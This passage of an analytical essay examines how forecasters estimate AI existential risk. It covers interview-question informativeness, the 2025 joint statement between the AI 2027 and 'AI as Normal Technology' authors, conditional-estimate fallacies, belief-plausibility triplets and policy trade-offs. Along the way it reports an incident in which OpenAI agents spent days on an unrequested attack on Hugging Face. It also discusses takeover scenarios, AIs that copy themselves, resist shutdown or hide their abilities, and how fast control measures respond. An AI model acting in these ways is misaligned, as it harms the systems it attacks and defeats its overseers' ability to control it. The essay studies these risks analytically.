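| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
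| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every question from the forecasting sites. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as those from the forecasting sites. For 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

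The second question in the table shows how specific these events are. The answer is yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. People would be unlikely to disagree for long about whether that had happened.

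The question about power-seeking is less clear after 2026. A yes requires developers to try to disable or destroy an AI by 2050 after it has hacked systems, gathered resources or manipulated people, with a cost threshold of $5 million. OpenAI contained the agents that hacked Hugging Face, but stopping a group of agents may not count as disabling the AI behind them.

Most of the top questions are about AI doing harm or being able to do it, but the question about the arrival of machines as intelligent as people scored only 0.14%. This fits the views of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration. News about capability changes the probability a sceptic gives to each capability level, but it doesn't change her total risk estimate much, because she thinks the risk is low at every level.

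The experts, whose average risk estimate was 17%, also valued questions about harm, but cared more than the superforecasters about whether researchers had aligned AI. One question they found particularly informative was whether the world will still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. McCaslin and colleagues are cautious about this comparison because the groups were small. The experts were also very worried and the superforecasters rather sceptical, so the difference could come from their views on risk rather than their training.

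Even the best question scored only 6.34%, so knowing its answer would leave nearly all the uncertainty in place. The forecasts were also difficult, some were made very quickly, and the comparison depends on eight people. Still, the study gives good evidence that the most popular questions about AI are a poor guide to extinction risk, at least for superforecasters. Nobody chose those questions for this purpose, and they may be interesting for other reasons.

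### The joint statement of 2025

"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" both came out in April 2025, and people often treat them as opposites. That July, some of their authors spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. In November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) described what the two sides shared. Its co-authors included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland from the AI 2027 team, and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who brought everyone together and wrote the first draft.

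The magazine Asterisk published the statement, which centres on "strong AGI". The statement uses this term for AI that can learn, adapt to new situations, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do just as well, but faster and more cheaply. This is a much higher standard than most definitions of AGI set.

Both sides agree that before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology. When AI automates one part of a job, people will move to another part, and the work that remains will limit overall progress. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all. Workers could not simply move to new tasks, because AI would be better at learning those too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful.

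Kokotajlo and Lifland agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about this scenario but assign it very different probabilities. In the Asterisk statement, the median date for strong AGI is 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for their colleague Thomas Larsen. All three dates are two to four years later than the ones they held when they published "AI 2027". Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

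They also disagree about how strong AGI would come about. AI 2027 predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because a system would need to learn from long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace. They think their framework might still be useful if strong AGI arrived slowly in this way.

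AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an earlier reply from the AI 2027 side, calls this the biggest disagreement. It predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and will become so capable that arguments about what it can't do would no longer matter.

The two sides also disagree about conditional risk, though the Asterisk statement gives no figures for it. Both agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat any AI system as possibly misaligned, and that developers need controls that would work even if alignment failed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to manage AI in large part through such controls. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree about weaker systems, but expect controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they think solving alignment is extremely important for strong AGI.

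Kokotajlo and Narayanan could both say "if strong AGI arrives soon, everything changes" and still give very different chances of catastrophe in that scenario. Kokotajlo might think that controls would probably fail, while Narayanan might think that they would probably hold if people had limited what the systems could do.

Some of the shared forecasts don't help much in deciding who is right. Both sides thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028, so GPT-6 Astra's high scores on that test in September 2026 are not much of a surprise for either. They disagree about what such scores mean, since Narayanan and Kapoor think a system can do very well on a programming benchmark without being able to replace programmers. Both sides also said that at the end of 2029 AI might still sometimes fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight to Paris.

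One shared expectation already looks doubtful. The Asterisk statement says that before strong AGI, AI will mostly be a tool and won't be able to operate autonomously for long periods. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents spent days on an attack nobody had asked for. They were far from strong AGI, so AI may stop behaving like a normal tool sooner than either side expected. The AI 2027 side had allowed for this in a footnote, which says AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives.

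The two sides also agree on many policies. They want AI companies to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to test systems during and after training, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They think governments need more technical expertise, and that the spread of AI products through the economy is generally good. They would not let current AI systems run nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making on their own.

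They also agree that it would be dangerous for a company to make very rapid progress in secret, although only the AI 2027 side expects an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor can support watching for one because doing so imposes little burden and openness has other benefits. They would be harder to persuade to support a burdensome precaution that made sense only if strong AGI was close, and the two sides would then have to return to their disagreement about the weights. Both sides said they were working together on measurements that would show which of the two futures we are heading for.

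## Where conditional agreement fails and what can still be agreed

The two sides of the joint statement could agree about a world with strong AGI partly because they had written down what they meant by "strong AGI". People who don't define their terms may accept the same condition while imagining different things. Conditional estimates can mislead in other ways, and some disagreement remains even when everyone avoids these mistakes.

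### One name for different systems

Nate Soares criticised Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, where Carlsmith replied. Carlsmith's estimate for a short, three-premise version of the argument is about 5%. Soares gives the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

Carlsmith and Soares were estimating slightly different things. Carlsmith's APS systems can plan strategically and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power. Soares used his own concept instead, AI that can think long and deeply enough to reach "the Scary Stuff". When Carlsmith asked what that included, Soares named unlimited hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology, direct hacking of human minds and unknown exploits in physics. An AI that ran brilliant election campaigns could meet Carlsmith's definition without meeting Soares's. Soares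 accepts that this difference might explain some of their apparent disagreement.

The best remedy is to drop the name and describe what the system can do. Carlsmith suggested something similar when he asked how optimistic Soares would be if takeoff were slower, a decisive lead were harder to get, or much more time passed between AGI and AI that could design lethal nanotechnology.

But adding detail to a condition may lead one side to think it will almost never hold. Carlsmith imagined a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before people stop it by turning off the internet. He expected the world to respond with research bans and even threats of war. Soares agreed that this might be enough to change people's minds, but he didn't expect it to happen, because the AI would have to be strong enough to kill millions but too weak to kill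 everyone. Their agreement about this scenario therefore barely narrows the gap between their overall risk estimates.

### Scenarios that lead to one another

Gradual disempowerment could end in a takeover, much as in Christiano's second story, where people already rely on AI too heavily by the time it turns against them. One forecaster might call this gradual disempowerment and another takeover, so they would give the two scenarios different weights even if they expected the same future.

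A forecaster who estimates the risks from gradual disempowerment and takeover separately can count the same future twice. She might give 10% to an existential catastrophe involving gradual disempowerment and 8% to one involving takeover. If 5 percentage points of each estimate cover the same futures, in which people first become dependent on AI and the AI then seizes power, her total is 13%, not the 18% she would get by adding the two.

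She can fix this by treating the sequence as a separate scenario, which gives 5% to disempowerment alone, 3% to takeover alone and 5% to one followed by the other. This is more useful than counting only the threat that comes first, because it shows where two precautions overlap. Less dependence on AI could remove up to ten percentage points of risk and better alignment up to eight, but the total risk is thirteen points because both figures include the five points for the sequence.

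Separate scenarios can also share causes. Sienicki and Sienicki analyse preventing a catastrophe separately from recovering after it, but point out that the same institutions may be responsible for both. A government too weak to regulate AI companies would probably also be bad at restoring food and electricity. Estimates of the chance of recovery should therefore assume the kind of government that let the disaster happen.

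### What a condition implies about the rest of the world

The condition "if superintelligence arrives" leaves out the date, which greatly affects the risk. Superintelligence in 2030 would arrive in a world with few relevant laws and no reliable method of alignment. It would probably also have come from very rapid self-improvement, which leaves less time to correct mistakes. If it arrived in 2090, researchers would have had sixty more years to work on alignment. Carlsmith asked Soares how his numbers would change if AGI came after 2070, and Soares said he would give humanity much better odds.

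Two people can disagree about the risk from superintelligence solely because they expect it at different times. Suppose both put the risk at 60% if superintelligence arrives before 2040 and at 10% if it arrives later this century. Assuming it arrives this century, the first person thinks there is an 80% chance that it arrives before 2040, and the second thinks there is a 20% chance. Their estimates of the risk, given arrival this century, should then be 50% and 20%. They would give the same estimate if the question specified whether superintelligence arrives before 2040 or later this century.

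A later date isn't safer in every respect. By 2090 people might have forgotten how to do much of the work they had handed to AI, which would make gradual disempowerment harder to reverse.

Estimates conditional on policy are especially easy to misread. A forecaster might put the risk at 8% if governments ban advanced AI by 2035 and at 5% if they don't. These estimates don't imply that she thinks a ban would increase the risk. She may expect governments to act only after a frightening incident, in which case a ban would mainly be evidence that such an incident had happened. To find out what she thinks a ban would achieve, we should describe a particular incident and ask her to estimate the risk afterwards with and without a ban.

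### The multiple-stage fallacy

Splitting an argument into many steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or at most about 2% overall.

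By late March Trump had passed four of the stages. A 50% chance of passing each of the other two implied a 25% chance overall, but prediction markets put it at 75%. A low estimate in 2015 may have been reasonable. Silver's mistake was probably in the last two stages, since a Trump who had already passed four would be a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind. One stage also proved unnecessary, because Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention.

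The same thing can happen with AI. Imagine someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the pessimists are right about AI in general. She gives each of three steps towards catastrophe a 95% chance if they are right and a 30% chance if they are wrong. Her beliefs imply a 28% risk of catastrophe, but she would get only 12% if she estimated each step by itself, at about 50%, and multiplied the three estimates. That is too low because each step that happens is evidence for the pessimists, so she should raise the second step to 67% if the first happens, and the third to 83% if both do.

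Soares thinks Carlsmith's report suffers from this problem. People who try to look reasonably uncertain give each step something near 50%, which multiplies out to about 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares seems to be affected too, since his own quick figures come to 69% with six premises and 77% with three.

Carlsmith replies that some claims do have many parts, and that we should multiply the probabilities of those parts. His example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thinks his argument needs at least three separate claims: that the AI arrives, that alignment is hard, and that we fail. Some of these seem mostly unrelated, since the difficulty of alignment doesn't obviously depend on when AGI arrives. Where several steps do depend on one underlying fact, such as whether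 Yudkowsky is right about AI in general, he would make that fact a premise and ask how likely it is.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but people may not adjust the later ones enough. *Threat Model Literature Review*, an online survey of published threat models, adds that people are rarely calibrated well enough to give any step a probability near 100%, which would lower the total further.

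I doubt that this explains most of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares, though.

Soares and Carlsmith differ most on whether alignment is much harder than building something that merely looks safe (90% for Soares, 40% for Carlsmith) and on whether the damage would grow into permanent disempowerment (95% and 40%). Putting just those two of Soares's figures into Carlsmith's calculation raises the result from 5% to 27%. A better way of multiplying the probabilities would not settle these disagreements, which are about AI and how people would respond to it.

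Soares also proposes arguing for survival in steps, to see whether the result still looks optimistic. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%. Carlsmith answers that we might survive even if one or more of these were missing. If we had a 40% chance of surviving in that case, the total would be 53.5%. An optimist responding to a similar argument for catastrophe has to show that the steps are unlikely, since catastrophe is more likely if it can happen without some of them.

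### Adding up many routes

The opposite error makes a catastrophe look too likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a short online post, points out that slightly overestimating each of many routes gives a total that is far too high. If ten separate routes each had a 0.5% chance, a forecaster who gave each one 2% would get a total of about 20% instead of 5%. People usually say only that there are many ways for AI to kill us, without openly adding up the probabilities, and leave the listener with the impression that one of them must work.

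In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler report that people judge an event more likely when they see its possible forms listed separately, and less likely when they see the forms of the alternative listed. A survey that described five ways for AI to cause extinction would therefore probably get higher estimates than one that asked only about extinction. Describing five ways to survive should lower the estimates.

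Critch and Tsimerman say that survival requires preventing all five of their kinds of omnicide. This is true by definition, but it doesn't establish how large the total risk is. If we had an independent 95% chance of avoiding each kind, the total risk would be 23%. At 99% each, it would be 5%. Hardly anyone has good grounds for choosing 99% over 95%, and the chances aren't independent anyway, because a government that could control its weapons well might also be better at stopping terrorists.

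A longer list can still improve an estimate, as when Noah Smith added bioterrorism to his. A forecaster can write down her total before she reads a list and then ask which items she had overlooked. If her total rises even though she had overlooked nothing, she should distrust the increase.

Both errors could put the true risk outside Dung's two bounds. Adding up overestimated probabilities for the routes to destruction can make the lower bound too high, and multiplying the chances that each survival story fails can make the upper bound too low.

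### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (May 2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes reporting the amount of evidence separately.

He explains the idea with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. At least one side has a star, so your "belief" in a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

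For AI, Lohn proposes that experts divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*), written as [*C*, *N*, *I*]. Belief is *C*, plausibility is *C* + *I*, and the probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*), which leaves out ignorance.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

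An expert with the first triplet thinks she knows everything relevant and that the outcome is effectively random. An expert with the second has almost no evidence either way. Both would give a P(doom) of 25%, but more research could completely change the second expert's estimate and should hardly affect the first's.

Lohn applies this to the adversarial collaboration, where the sceptics began at 0.1% and the concerned participants at 25%. The groups would give those probabilities if the sceptics held [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned participants held [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both would then have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and would disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they didn't know. Lohn doubts that this describes the real groups, because the concerned participants gave reasons for expecting a disaster.

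He suggests that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. This seems worth doing because the extra questions take little time and could show that two people with very different estimates both think the evidence is poor.

The method can't supply the missing evidence, and Lohn admits that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable. They also have less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability. Nobody can work out a triplet from a probability alone, so the existing surveys can't be converted without asking the respondents again.

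When ignorance is high, the probability in the formula is also very unstable. Moving 0.001 from ignorance to certainty of catastrophe changes [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] to [0.002, 0.003, 0.995] and raises the probability from 25% to 40%. With complete ignorance, the formula divides zero by zero.

Combining experts' estimates is even harder. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32% and its plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, the combined belief falls to 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn considers it an important shortcoming that there are several rules with different and sometimes strange results.

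A range from 0.1% to 99.7% also doesn't help a government decide what to do. Lohn thinks high plausibility might motivate stronger action, but a claim can be highly plausible in his sense merely because we know little about it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, observes that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions. Governments need some way to decide which poorly understood dangers deserve money, and Lohn's three numbers don't provide one.

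### Why well-informed people can still disagree

Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to imply that honest, rational people can't go on disagreeing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) summarizes it as showing that rational Bayesian agents must have identical posteriors if they have identical priors and common knowledge of each other's posteriors and rationality. A prior is a person's probability before she sees the evidence, and a posterior is her probability afterwards. Common knowledge of posteriors means that each person knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end.

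The theorem is valid, but it assumes identical priors, and people who argue about AI don't have them. Bostrom and colleagues call that assumption problematic in general, and it is especially doubtful here. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration brought very different general outlooks to the same arguments. People who start with different priors about dice or the weather end up close together because they see so many results, but nobody has seen a superintelligence.

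Suppose two people see the same evidence, which is 20 times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. If one initially put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and the other at 10%, correct reasoning should take the first to about 2% and the second to 69%.

The other person's estimate should still count for something. If a sceptic realises that she would have had a much higher prior if she had studied with different people, she has a reason to be less sure of the prior she has. The same is true of the person she disagrees with, so this supports humility on both sides more than it supports any particular estimate.

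### Measures that help in several scenarios

People can support the same precaution without agreeing on a probability. The table gives rough judgements of how much some measures would help against four routes to catastrophe.

| Measure | One superintelligence | Many near-human systems | Gradual disempowerment | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits and incident reports | Some | Much | Little | Some |
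| Stronger computer security | Some | Much | Little | Much |
| Keeping AI from running weapons or governments by itself | Little | Much | Some | Little |
| Alignment research | Much | Much | Little, and could do harm | Little |
| Screening orders for biological materials | Little | Some | None | Much |
| Legal rights to income and a say in decisions | None | Little | Much | None |
| Limiting advanced AI to a few developers | Disputed | Some | Could do harm | Much |

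Computer security perhaps has the widest support. Good security makes it harder for an AI to copy itself to other machines, for a criminal to steal a model, and for agents to break into a company during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor want it as part of resilience, and Karnofsky's scenario of AIs quietly renting servers gives people who fear an AI takeover a reason to want it too. It might also keep an early system from growing into a superintelligence.

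Audits and whistleblower protections, which both sides endorsed in the joint statement of November 2025, are instead useful because they help people find out which scenario they are in. The statement also advises keeping current AI from running nuclear weapons or government decisions on its own. This helps at least indirectly, because people who still make those decisions will be better able to respond to what they learn. It also lowers the risk of an AI-driven war, a risk the table leaves out.

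People who agree on a measure may still disagree about how much to give up for it. Analysts A and B had total risk estimates of 29% and 0.8%. A precaution that removed a tenth of the risk in every scenario would lower A's estimate by 2.9 percentage points and B's by 0.08. B should support it if it requires little sacrifice, but A would be willing to give up about 36 times as much. This is probably why the joint statement contains many measures that require little sacrifice and no halt to AI development.

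No measure in the table helps much against all four routes. A government that adopted only the measures with the broadest support would do very little about gradual disempowerment. The most useful measures against that route, such as a tax on AI use that pays for a secure income, do almost nothing about the other three.

### Where the measures conflict

Limiting access to advanced AI is the clearest case of a measure that lowers one risk and raises another. If only three companies have the strongest models, a terrorist will find it harder to get one without safeguards. But those companies, or the governments that control them, will have far more power over everyone else, and people will have fewer alternatives if the companies abuse it.

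Whether restricting access to AI lowers the total risk depends on how likely each catastrophe is without the restriction. Suppose two people agree that the policy would cut the risk of catastrophic misuse by three-quarters and raise the risk of permanent rule by a small group from 1% to 3%. If one of them puts the misuse risk at 4%, her total would fall from 5% to 4%. If the other puts it at 1%, his total would rise from 2% to 3.25%. They should therefore vote differently on the policy even though they agree about its effects.

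Yudkowsky and Soares would object that both have missed the main point. On the view they set out in 2025, only a worldwide halt would help, and leaving the work to three careful companies would not. But Narayanan and Kapoor objected in May 2026 that keeping AI scarce takes ever more control. This applies to a halt more than to most restrictions, since somebody would have to monitor the chips and act against countries that refused to comply. A person can accept both arguments, but she then has to decide whether she fears superintelligence more than the powers needed to prevent it.

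Governments could make this conflict less severe by restricting only the few abilities that matter most for mass killing, such as help with designing pathogens, and leaving other uses open. Several countries could also share control over the strongest systems and let courts and outside auditors see what the developers do. These measures would not remove the conflict entirely, because a body with enough power to stop every dangerous project could itself be dangerous.

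Alignment research is another example, since people may delegate more to AI they trust. This is a good reason to protect people's legal rights and practical skills alongside the research, rather than to do less of it.

Disagreement can itself add to the danger. Bostrom and colleagues describe what they call the unilateralist's curse: when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, even if everyone means well. In their model, each person's estimate of the step's value contains a random error. If the step is harmful by an amount equal to the typical size of these errors (one standard deviation), each person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. With five people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58%.

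Five AI companies that each decide for themselves whether a powerful system is safe to release would be in this position, and they also have commercial reasons to be optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in such a situation become less willing to act alone. A sceptic could accept this advice without raising her estimate of the risk. But the curse also works the other way when any one party can block a step that would benefit everyone. For example, if every country had a veto over a safety treaty, the most suspicious government would decide whether it passed.

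### Agreeing in advance

People who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can agree now on what to do if it does. They might decide that if an outside evaluator finds that a model can copy itself and resist shutdown, the developer must stop training stronger models until it can show that its controls work. Someone who thinks this will never happen should expect to give up nothing by agreeing. Narayanan and Kapoor's work with the AI 2027 team on shared measurements could help people choose which findings should trigger such commitments.

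A promise of this kind can fail for the same reasons as a conditional forecast. If the trigger is only "AGI", companies will argue about whether they have built it, so the trigger needs to be something an evaluator can test. Even then, a system that hides its abilities might never set off the trigger. The response also has to be faster than the danger. OpenAI took about a week to find out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. A rule that takes effect a week after the trigger would be too slow for the takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

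They would therefore want the trigger to come much earlier, at a level of ability that Narayanan and Kapoor consider fairly harmless. The promise would now require the sceptics to give up something they value, because they expect AI to reach that level. The two sides could still bargain over where to put the trigger, and each further test of what AI systems can do, and of how well people can stop them, would give them a better basis for bargaining than their priors.
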